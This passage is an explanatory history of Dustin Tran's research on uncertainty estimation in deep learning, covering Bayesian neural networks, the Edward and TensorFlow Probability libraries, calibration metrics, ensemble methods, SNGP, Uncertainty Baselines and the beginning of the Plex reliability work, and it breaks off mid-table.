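# Dustin Tran's work on uncertainty in deep learning and the reliability research agenda

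## Bayesian neural networks and the software Tran built for them, 2016 to 2019

Dustin Tran is a machine-learning researcher who earned his doctorate at Columbia University under David Blei and Andrew Gelman. He then built software and benchmarks at Google for judging how much to trust a neural network's predictions. According to his homepage, he later worked on Google's Gemini models and moved to xAI, where he led the post-training team as of early 2026.

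A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the outputs fit a set of examples. It ends with one setting of the weights, and after that the same input always gives the same output. A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, such as 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so it does express some uncertainty. But those probabilities are calculated as if that one setting were right. Another random start would have led to different weights that fit the examples about equally well, and the two networks might disagree completely about an unfamiliar photograph. Someone who sees only one network's output can't tell whether the other would disagree.

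### What a posterior over weights adds

A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over the weights. It starts from a prior p(θ), which expresses what weights θ seem plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

A prediction for a new input x is then an average over every setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

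p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

If three equally probable settings of a network's weights give a photograph probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.15 of showing a cat, the average is 0.68, well below two of the three. The average is also 0.68 if every setting gives 0.68. In the first case the doubt is about the weights, and more training data would probably settle it. In the second the picture is ambiguous under all three settings, and more data of the same sort will not help. Researchers call the first kind model uncertainty and the second data uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Chang, 2021) defines probabilistic deep learning as deep learning that accounts for both.

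Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues (2016) introduced their first library, in *Edward*, with a toy problem that involves both data uncertainty and model uncertainty. They generated 50 points along a cosine curve between −3 and 3 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. That noise is data uncertainty, and it stays at 0.1 however many points one collects. Between −3 and 3, networks drawn from a good posterior should roughly agree on the curve. At x = 6 there are no data to constrain the networks, and the spread of their predictions there is model uncertainty. For a numerical prediction like this one, the total variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the networks' means.

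### Calibration and its blind spot

None of this is worth much unless the resulting probabilities hold up against outcomes. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

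ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, a gap of 0.10. It makes another 100 at 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right, a gap of zero. Each group is half of the 200 predictions, so the ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

A model can have a low ECE without telling easy cases from hard ones. The 100 predictions at 0.6 might consist of 50 easy cases, all correct, and 50 hard ones, of which only 10 are correct. The total is still 60, so the group adds nothing to the error. In the extreme case, a forecaster who knows that 30% of patients have a disease gives every patient a probability of 0.3. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is 0.5 for this forecaster, which is no better than chance.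 ECE is therefore informative only alongside accuracy or a ranking measure such as AUROC.

Averaging over a posterior does not guarantee calibration, because the result depends on the prior, whether the model suits the data, and how closely one can approximate the posterior.

### Variational inference, step by step

The denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule is an integral over all possible weights, and nobody can compute it for a network with millions of them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral by sampling weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region of the weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. It can be very accurate but is usually slow. Variational inference requires less computation and turns the problem into optimization, which deep-learning software already does well.

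1. Choose a family of simple distributions q(θ). The common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Write the objective. It is the expected log-likelihood of the data under q, minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the prior: E_q[log p(y | x, θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)). The first term rewards weights that fit the data and the second charges for moving away from the prior.
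3. Sample weights. Draw ε from a standard normal and set each weight to μ + σε, which puts the randomness in ε and leaves μ and σ as ordinary adjustable numbers.
4. Take gradients of the objective with respect to μ and σ, adjust them a little, and repeat from step 3.

Maximizing the objective brings q closer to the true posterior, even though the posterior does not appear in the objective. The objective plus the divergence of q from the posterior equals log p(D), which does not depend on q, so raising the objective must lower the divergence. With a large dataset, one estimates the likelihood term from a random batch of M of the N examples and scales it up by N/M.

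When the prior is a standard normal, the penalty in step 2 is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each weight. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no penalty. A weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of about 3.8, so it must improve the fit by at least that much to offset the penalty.

Using a Gaussian for each weight doubles the parameter count, since every weight needs a mean and a spread. Assuming the weights are independent is a more serious problem. If the data determine only the sum of two weights, the true posterior is a long, thin ridge, and independent Gaussians can cover only a short stretch of it, so they understate the uncertainty. But tracking every correlation is infeasible for large networks, because a million weights would need about 500 billion numbers.

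Much of Tran's doctoral-era research was about step 1, finding richer families that are still practical to compute with. His homepage lists a 2015 method that uses copulas to restore dependence between variables, and hierarchical variational models from 2016. He was also second author of the 2017 paper on automatic differentiation variational inference, a method that eliminates most of the derivation by hand and is available in Stan, an established language for Bayesian statistics.

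### Edward and TensorFlow Probability

Edward made this kind of inference available in a general library. It is named after the statistician George Edward Pelham Box, who described modelling as a loop of building a model, fitting it, criticizing the fit and revising the model. For the cosine problem, the user declares each weight and bias of a small network as a `Normal` random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output as a `Normal` centred on the network's prediction. A second set of normals, with adjustable parameters, serves as q. Edward then builds the objective and runs the gradient steps, 1,000 in this example, using TensorFlow, Google's library for numerical computing. To criticize the fit, the user can draw whole networks from the fitted distribution and plot their curves against the data.

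Many probabilistic programming languages treated the inference engine as a black box. *Deep Probabilistic Programming* (Tran, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) describes software that lets users change the parts of the inference engine. A call to `ed.Inference` pairs each unknown quantity with its approximation and each observed quantity with its data. Users can swap one algorithm for another, or alternate two that each handle part of the model. Tran and his colleagues demonstrated this by running nine variants of inference on one generative model of handwritten digits, each an easy modification of the same script.

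They also reported that Edward was at least 35 times faster than Stan at logistic regression on 581,012 data points, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients. Edward took 4.9 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), while Stan took 171 seconds on a single CPU core and in double precision. On the same 12-core CPU, Edward took 8.2 seconds and its Python rival PyMC3 took 30, which made Edward a bit under four times as fast. An earlier version of the paper listed PyMC3 at 361 seconds because of a bug, which the team corrected after talking to Thomas Wiecki. The more durable finding was that Edward ran as fast as handwritten TensorFlow, so its convenience added no runtime.

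Edward needed probability distributions that ran on GPUs and worked with automatic differentiation. *TensorFlow Distributions* (Dillon, Langmore and colleagues, 2017), on which Tran was third of ten authors, described the library that supplied them. The user names a distribution and its parameters, then asks for samples or log-probabilities. The library handles numerical stability and keeps track of array shapes. For example, ten samples from a batch of three two-dimensional normals come back as a 10 × 3 × 2 array. The library also offers "bijectors", reversible transformations that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping track of its density. The team deliberately left out approximate inference.

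TensorFlow Probability added two levels of tools above the distributions and bijectors. According to *Probabilistic Deep Learning with Probabilistic Neural Networks and Deep Probabilistic Models* (2021), the first is for building models and includes network layers with uncertainty, and the second is for Bayesian inference. Simple models require very little code. In the example on the TensorFlow website, the user simulates 100,000 yes-or-no outcomes from a model with a coefficient of 1.618, names the type of model and calls one fitting function, which returns approximately 1.618.

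### Edward2 and Bayesian Layers

In *Simple, Distributed, and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming* (2018), Tran, Hoffman and colleagues reduced the abstractions in Edward2 to one, the random variable. The user writes an ordinary Python function that simulates data, and there is no inference object.

Tracing makes this workable. Most inference algorithms need the joint log-probability of a model's variables, which a simulator does not supply directly. A tracer intercepts the program each time it creates a random variable, sets the variable to a value the user has supplied, and adds its log-probability to a running total. When the program finishes, the total is the joint log-probability. The core of the tracer is ten lines of code. The user then writes the training procedure as plain numerical code and can decide how to split it across TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Throughput on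 two image models grew in proportion to the number of chips, from 1 to 256.

The speedups in the abstract are again larger than the measured ones. Tran and colleagues claimed that their sampler ran 100 times faster than Stan and 37 times faster than PyMC3 on the same logistic regression data. They measured 201 milliseconds per step for Stan, 74.8 for PyMC3 and 2.3 for Edward2 on eight GPUs, which gives speedups of about 87 and 33. On one GPU, the speedups were about 21 over Stan and 8 over PyMC3. On a CPU, Edward2 was less than 10% faster than PyMC3.

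They acknowledged that the design drops high-level conveniences that practitioners often want, and they recommended other languages for people who need automated inference. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022), an outside assessment, rates Edward2 as well suited to large datasets and models with many dimensions, but finds its syntax verbose and its interception mechanism challenging for inexperienced users.

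*Bayesian Layers* (Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2018), presented at NeurIPS in 2019, offered an easier way to build Bayesian neural networks. Most people build networks by stacking ready-made layers, and the paper proposed Bayesian versions with the same interface. In Keras, TensorFlow's toolkit for this, a standard `Dense` layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Its constructor takes one argument for the weights' starting values and another for a penalty on them. `VariationalDense` uses the first for a Gaussian over the weights with a trainable mean and standard deviation, and the second for the KL divergence from a standard normal prior. On each pass, the layer draws a weight matrix from the Gaussian and multiplies the input by it.

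The user changes the layer's name, for example from `Conv2D`, the standard layer for images, to `VariationalConv2D`. The user then collects the penalties that the layers have stored, scales them, and adds them to the training loss. To make a prediction, the user runs the same input through the network several times and averages the results. Other layers in the package place the uncertainty elsewhere, such as in the outputs or, using a Gaussian process, in the whole function.

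However, each layer carries its own inference method, so the design is poorly suited to algorithms that must handle all the weights together, especially MCMC.

To demonstrate scale, Tran and colleagues made the attention and feedforward layers Bayesian in a translation model with 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting model had over 5 billion parameters, roughly double for the reason given above, and they trained it on 512 TPU cores. It matched state-of-the-art perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and its predictions had higher variance. They suggested that this "may" mean the model accounts for uncertainty more correctly. This inference is weak, because higher variance is an improvement only if it appears where the model goes wrong, and they reported no calibration test to check that. In a second experiment, they swapped Bayesian layers into an agent that plans by predicting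 what its actions will lead to. It scored 614 on a simulated running task, the same as the original agent. Both experiments show that the software worked at scale, but not whether the extra parameters improved the uncertainty estimates.

Chang considers it redundant and computationally demanding to account for uncertainty in many successive layers, and recommends using a few probabilistic layers in well-chosen places. Plex, the 2022 study of large pretrained models, later drew on Edward2's layers.

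### Use and upkeep

There is little evidence about who used these libraries. Dillon and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Google used TensorFlow Distributions in production systems, and that Google Brain and DeepMind used it in research prototypes. They were in a position to know, but they were describing their own software and gave no numbers.

Tran did not maintain Edward for long. In October 2018, two years after its release, he wrote on its user forum, under the name dustin, "Unfortunately no re:maintenance." He said he had too many other systems and projects, and sent people to TensorFlow's support channels. A May 2025 snapshot from ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates the last change to Edward's repository to March 2024. It also lists 4,841 stars, but stars are bookmarks and a poor measure of use.

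TensorFlow Probability has lasted better. Stewart (2022) posted *Is TFP in active development?* to its mailing list on behalf of an education company choosing its tools. The developer Rif Saurous answered that Google still maintained and used the library, but that development had slowed because the team considered it fairly mature. Another participant saw a slowdown across TensorFlow as a whole and pointed to JAX, Google's newer numerical library, on which TensorFlow Probability also runs.

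The dependence on TensorFlow has since become awkward. TensorFlow Probability's *Release notes* for version 0.25 warn that the library does not work with Keras 3, the current version, so people who use it with TensorFlow must also install Keras 2. Arch Linux's *Package Details* page still listed version 0.25 in April 2026. This is only a hint that releases have become rare, because distributors can lag behind developers.

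Edward's lack of a maintainer gave its users a reason to leave, and Stan, PyMC and Pyro (a similar language built on TensorFlow's competitor PyTorch) were all real alternatives. Some users may have moved to TensorFlow Probability or JAX instead. The repository counts don't show how many left or where they went. Stan was only partly a rival, since it includes the automatic variational method that Tran helped to develop.

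Google's Edward2 is still available. Its repository received changes as late as July 2025, according to ecosyste.ms. According to its project page as of July 2026, it is "a passion project maintained by part-timers" who very rarely update the stable version. The page directs anyone who wants research-ready code to Uncertainty Baselines, the collection of benchmarks that Tran and others at Google built next.

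## From Bayesian posteriors to ensembles and shared benchmarks, 2019 to 2021

Tran's libraries made Bayesian networks easier to build, but researchers still did not know whether such networks gave better uncertainty estimates than simpler methods, especially on data unlike the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison. Its corresponding authors were Jasper Snoek of Google and Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, who soon worked closely with Tran. Some of the Bayesian networks in the comparison used Flipout, a sampling technique Tran had helped to develop, but he was not an author of the paper.

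### Calibration under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on normal data, then tested them without retraining on increasingly shifted data. For CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths, making 80 shifted versions of each test set. They also tested classifiers on handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, advertising records and bacterial DNA.

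Besides variational inference, the main methods were temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen to work best on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. If the raw scores for two classes are 4 and 0, dividing them by 2 lowers the network's confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction many times, switching off a new random set of the network's units each time, and averages the results.

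A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of several copies of one network, each trained in full from its own random initialization. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their predicted probabilities. The method requires no prior or approximate posterior, but ten copies take ten times as much computation to train and run as one network, and ten times as much storage.

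Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
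| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | no result | no result |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's lead is largest where the distortion does the most harm. Temperature scaling works well on undistorted images but falls behind on distorted ones, which makes sense because its single parameter is fitted on undistorted data. On the advertising records, the model did worse with temperature scaling than without it.

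There were exceptions. Dropout had the lowest ECE on heavily scrambled advertising records, and variational inference was the most robust method on handwritten digits. But variational inference did poorly on the advertising data, and the team struggled to get it working on ImageNet. Even the ensemble was far from reliable on DNA test data that included unknown bacteria, where fewer than 65% of its predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

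Size alone is unlikely to explain the ensemble's lead over a single network, even though a ten-member ensemble has ten times the weights. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, which roughly quadruples the weights, but calibration under medium and strong shift did not improve. Five members, with five times the weights of a single network, already gave most of the ensemble's gain.

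### Faults in ECE

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019), with Tran as last author, argued that ECE was a poor measure of calibration. It evaluates only the class a model ranks first, though a doctor may also care about the second or third most likely disease. It also groups predictions by confidence, usually into equal ranges, and since networks make most predictions with very high confidence, one or two groups tend to determine the score.

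Errors inside a group can also cancel. Suppose a group holds 100 predictions at 0.82 confidence, of which 92 are right, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in each set, but the whole group's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the group adds nothing to ECE.

Nixon and colleagues proposed two replacements. Static calibration error (SCE) repeats the calculation for every class's probability and averages over the classes. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) also sets the boundaries so that each group holds the same number of predictions. With K classes and R groups,

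ACE = (1 / KR) Σ |accuracy − confidence|, summed over every group in every class.

How effective a calibration method appears can depend on the measure. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the model's accuracy on held-out predictions with similar confidence, so it corrects almost exactly the error that ECE measures. On ImageNet it cut ECE by 78%, from 0.0669 to 0.0147. When the team calculated the error separately for each class, the cut was only 19%, from 0.2237 to 0.1810.

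Despite these faults, the evidence still favors ensembles, because Ovadia and colleagues also used the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. A forecaster can't get the best Brier score by predicting the average rate for every case. On distorted ImageNet images, the ensemble's median Brier score was 0.667 and the single network's was 0.733 (lower is better).

The new measures are still in use, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) includes both. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that the widely used code for SCE does not follow the paper's definition. Two published SCE scores may therefore measure different things.

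### Doubts about the Bayesian posterior

Ovadia and colleagues had tested approximations to the posterior, so defenders of Bayesian networks could blame any poor results on the approximations. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tried to test the posterior itself in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Snoek and Rodolphe Jenatton, both Google researchers, were co-authors. The Tran on the author list is Linh Tran, not Dustin.

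They drew samples with MCMC, checked the accuracy of the sampling with new diagnostics, and varied a temperature T:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 the posterior is "cold" and concentrates on the weights that were already more probable. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable at T = 0.1. This has the same effect on the data term as counting every training example ten times.

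On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy markedly, and even at 0.0001 the cold posterior beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier successes had relied on a similar adjustment, in one case because of a coding mistake.

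This was a problem for the research programme Tran had started in. Richer variational families approximate the true posterior more closely, which is of little use if that posterior predicts badly.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that Bayesian networks perform close to their best at T = 1 and that cooling may even hurt. It attributes the reported benefit of cooling largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. This is a serious reply to the claim that the posterior is bad, but it is less useful to people who can compute only a rough approximation of the posterior.

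Tran's own group had trouble with the rough approximations too. In *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) trained a standard variational network, with a Gaussian over every weight, on CIFAR-10. After extensive tuning, it reached 94.7% accuracy with 73 million parameters, while an ordinary network reached 96.0% with half as many.

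In their NeurIPS 2020 tutorial, *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan listed three challenges with Bayesian methods. First, recent methods tweaked Bayes' rule until it was unclear what the model was. Second, the two terms in the variational objective made training difficult and called for new heuristics. Third, Bayesian averaging makes sense when the model is well specified, which is hard to achieve with deep networks. The three also criticized the standard normal prior, the default in Tran's Bayesian Layers, because it was too strong a constraint and did not account for the network's structure.

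They explained the ensembles' success using work by Stanislav Fort and others. Many separate regions of the weight space fit the data well. A variational approximation usually describes one of them, while networks with different random starts end up in different ones. The tutorial still distinguished ensembles from Bayesian methods. A Bayesian method weights an infinite collection of functions by prior and posterior, whereas an ensemble is a finite collection that can be combined in any way.

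### BatchEnsemble

The main obstacle to ensembles was cost. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, reduced it by having the members share most of their weights. Each layer has one shared matrix W, and each member i has two vectors of its own, r_i and s_i. The member's weights are

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

Here r_i s_iᵀ is the outer product, a matrix of every entry of r_i times every entry of s_i, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Suppose W has rows (4, 6) and (3, 8), r_i is (1, 2) and s_i is (1, 0.5). The outer product has rows (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), so this member's weights have rows (4, 3) and (6, 8).

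A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights. Each ensemble member adds two vectors of 1,024 numbers, so four members add 8,192 numbers, less than 1% of that total. A deep ensemble of four would need 4,194,304 weights for the same layer. The savings are smaller for narrower layers. In ResNet-32, a small image network, four members added 10%.

The computer can scale the input by r_i, multiply by W and scale the result by s_i. This gives the same answer as using the member's own matrix, so the separate matrices never have to be built. Different examples in one batch can therefore pass through different members in a single matrix multiplication. To make a prediction, the computer copies the input once per member and averages the outputs. Wen and colleagues measured a threefold reduction in both time and memory over an ordinary ensemble when using four members.

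On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a single network reached 78.3% accuracy, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and a full ensemble 81.0%. BatchEnsemble therefore achieved about three quarters of the full ensemble's gain, but it needed 50% more training steps than the single network because each member saw only part of each batch. Its effect on calibration was less dependable. On ImageNet, Dusenberry and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5% but worsened calibration, increasing ECE from 0.039 to 0.053.

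Wen and colleagues also used these vectors to train one network on 100 tasks in sequence. Each task had its own vectors, which together added only 20% to the network's size. The network kept its performance on earlier tasks because later training did not overwrite their weights. But they trained the shared matrix only on the first task, so nothing learned from one later task could help with another.

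### Rank-1 networks, hyperparameter ensembles and MIMO

Dusenberry and colleagues combined BatchEnsemble with variational inference. They kept one fixed value for each entry of W and put distributions only on r and s, which reduced the inference problem from millions of numbers to thousands. On ImageNet, this rank-1 network had an ECE of 0.017 with 26 million parameters, compared with 0.031 for a slightly more accurate deep ensemble with 147 million.

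In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), Wenzel, Snoek, Tran and Jenatton varied the networks' training settings as well as their random starts. Their procedure trains many networks with random settings, selects a few that work well together, retrains each from several starts and selects again. The resulting ensembles beat deep ensembles of the same size on CIFAR-100, but building them requires training many networks that the final ensemble leaves out.

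Of these methods, MIMO (multi-input multi-output) needs the fewest extra resources. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) gave one network several unrelated images at once and trained it to classify each at a separate output. At test time, they fed it several copies of the same image and averaged the outputs. The extra inputs and outputs increased the number of parameters by 0.03%, and the predictions were as diverse as those of separately trained networks. The ensemble members share one network's capacity, which limits how many it can hold.

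### SNGP and distance from the training data

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. If an input is far from both that boundary and anything in the training data, the classifier will be confidently wrong. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give the example of a weather chatbot whose users may ask about anything.

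They first worked out how a model should predict if it has to guard against the worst case. It should weight its own prediction by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and spread the remaining weight evenly over the classes. Suppose a ten-class model is 95% confident, but the input has only a 20% chance of belonging to the domain. Its confidence should then be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27.

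SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, approximates this with a single network and two changes.

1. **A Gaussian process as the last layer.** A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs have similar outputs. SNGP measures the similarity of two inputs by exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their representations in the last hidden layer. The similarity is 1 at distance 0 and about 0.01 at distance 3. Far from all the training examples, the data say almost nothing about the output, and its variance rises towards the prior value. An exact calculation is too expensive, so SNGP uses 1,024 random cosine features, which turn the problem into Bayesian linear regression. One pass through the data at the end of training is enough to calculate the variances.
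2. **Spectral normalization in the hidden layers.** The last layer sees only representations, and a network might give a strange input the same representation as a familiar one. Many modern networks consist of blocks that add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g changes distances by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, the block can't shrink a distance by more than a factor of 1 − α or stretch it by more than 1 + α. SNGP enforces such a limit by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches vectors too much.

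The mathematical guarantee is loose in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance could still shrink to a thousandth of its size or grow 58-fold, so the case for SNGP depends on experiments. In one, a language model sorted requests to a digital assistant into 150 services and had to detect requests that belonged to none, a task called open set recognition. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary network, 0.922 with spectral normalization alone, 0.941 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.969 with both.

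Liu et al. and Dusenberry et al. both used the image network Wide ResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10, so their results can be compared.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.0 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Standard variational network | 94.7 | 0.029 | 0.181 |
| BatchEnsemble | 96.2 | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Rank-1 network (Gaussian) | 96.3 | 0.008 | 0.080 |
| SNGP | 95.9 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
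| Deep ensemble | 96.6 | 0.010 | 0.087 |

On distorted images, both the rank-1 network and SNGP come close to the deep ensemble's calibration or beat it. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image and the ensemble 38.1, but this comparison may overstate SNGP's speed advantage. The two papers give the same scores for the deep ensemble, yet Dusenberry and colleagues describe four members and Liu and colleagues ten. If the scores came from four members, the ensemble would take about 16 milliseconds, and SNGP would be 2.5 times as fast instead of six.

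The follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), presents distance from the training data as a complement to distance from the class boundary and recommends using both.

Author lists are a rough guide to who did what, since the senior researcher usually comes last. Lakshminarayanan led the original work on deep ensembles and was last author on SNGP. Snoek was last author on the 2019 comparison, and Jenatton on hyperparameter ensembles. Tran was second of three authors on BatchEnsemble and last on the papers about calibration measures, rank-1 networks and MIMO. Several of the first authors were students, interns or residents at Google. The strongest evidence for ensembles thus came from Snoek, Lakshminarayanan and their co-authors, while Tran mostly helped make ensembles less computationally demanding and improve the tests.

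### Uncertainty Baselines

With so many methods available, small differences in set-up could decide which one looked best. Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan announced a common code base in their tutorial, and it merged with an earlier benchmark project at Oxford. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), which lists Tran last of 26 authors, described the code base. It held 83 baselines, or ready-made implementations for others to compare against, covering 19 methods on 9 tasks.

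Nado and colleagues wanted to fix several problems. Researchers often compared a new method with too few rivals, or with rivals they had barely tuned, and later reviews often found that a simpler method did better. Papers used different protocols, so their numbers did not match. Much of the published code was undocumented, untested and unmaintained, and Nado and colleagues said this was also true of the code from the 2019 comparison.

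Each experiment in Uncertainty Baselines is a standalone script that contains its whole training procedure, with default settings that reproduce the best known result. Tran and Nado explain in their 2021 slides, *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*, that a newcomer can copy one file and change it without learning a framework, but the maintainers have to repeat code and make each improvement in many places.

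The most practical task is detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. It tests selective prediction, in which the model handles cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to a doctor. The tutorial shows why the exact probabilities matter. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a diseased eye and 1 for a false alarm. If the probability of disease is p, the expected penalty is 10p for calling the eye healthy and 1 − p for calling it diseased. The model should report disease whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A model that gives 5% when the true probability is 15% makes the wrong choice, even though both numbers are well below one half.

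The team also documented its tuning best for retinopathy. They ran two rounds of 50 trials, chose the settings that did best on validation data, retrained with ten random seeds and published the records. For the other main image and text tasks, they referred readers to each method's own paper for tuning details. The methods in those papers had not all been tuned in the same way, so part of the original problem remained.

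### Who used it

Tran and Nado's slides list 14 papers under "Who uses it?". At least two, the SNGP paper and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, are the team's own, and a third is led by Ben Adlam, whom the tutorial thanks as a colleague. So the list contains at most eleven papers from outside this group, less than a year after the announcement. The slides also mention several unnamed product launches inside Google that used the code for experiments.

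This is evidence of modest early use, much of it by people close to the project. Later use is hard to count, partly because of the library's design. The team encouraged people to copy single scripts into their own projects, and those who did may never have installed the library or appeared among its users.

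## Plex and the testing of large pretrained models, 2021 to 2022

Much of the research on ensembles and Bayesian networks responded to a worrying result in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that depth and width both affected calibration. If that trend had continued, each new generation of larger networks would have needed more correction than the last.

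### Accurate models that were also well calibrated

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether the trend had continued. Tran was one of the eight authors, all at Google. They ran 180 image classifiers from 16 families on 79 datasets: the ordinary ImageNet test images, 75 distorted versions of them, and three other collections, one of which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. Most of the recent models had been pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, or trained further on the task at hand.

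Two of the most accurate model families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier image networks. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them with a transformer, an architecture originally designed for language, while MLP-Mixer consists entirely of simple fully connected layers.

Larger models tended to be slightly less well calibrated. A larger ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. On heavily distorted images, however, the larger models were better calibrated in most families.

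More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The team speculated that architecture was responsible for the improvement.

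They also found that the number of groups used to calculate ECE could reverse a conclusion. Across one family of models, ECE rose with the error rate when they used one number of groups and fell with it when they used another. This happens mainly because chance produces some ECE even in a perfectly calibrated model. The team usually divided 40,000 test images into 100 groups of 400. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 400 predictions at 0.5 confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 0.5 by about 0.02 on average. At 0.9 confidence, the average difference is about 0.012. Smaller groups increase these differences, and the effect is greater for less accurate models because more of their predictions are near 0.5. The team therefore judged models on ECE and error rate together, and checked the results against the Brier score.

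Minderer and colleagues used selective prediction to compare a more accurate model with a better calibrated one, assigning a fixed penalty to each case a model declined and another to each mistake. The first model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the second's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. However, calibration has little effect on this test, because at a fixed abstention rate a model declines its least confident cases. The total penalty therefore depends on how the model ranks cases, not on whether its probabilities are right. The probabilities matter when a user sets a threshold based on the penalties, as in the 9% rule for retinal disease.

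### How Plex defines and tests reliability

*PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the testing well beyond accuracy and calibration. Plex stands for "pretrained large model extensions". The paper has 26 authors from Google and Oxford. According to its contribution statement, Tran provided the vision, led the writing and experiment design, and designed and tuned Plex. Jeremiah Liu led the language experiments, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan helped set the direction, and Jenatton ran many of the ensemble evaluations.

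The Plex paper borrowed the term "reliability" from engineering and defined it as the "ability for a model to work consistently across real-world settings". It divided reliability into three areas and ten types of task.

| Area | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration, selective prediction, open set recognition, label uncertainty |
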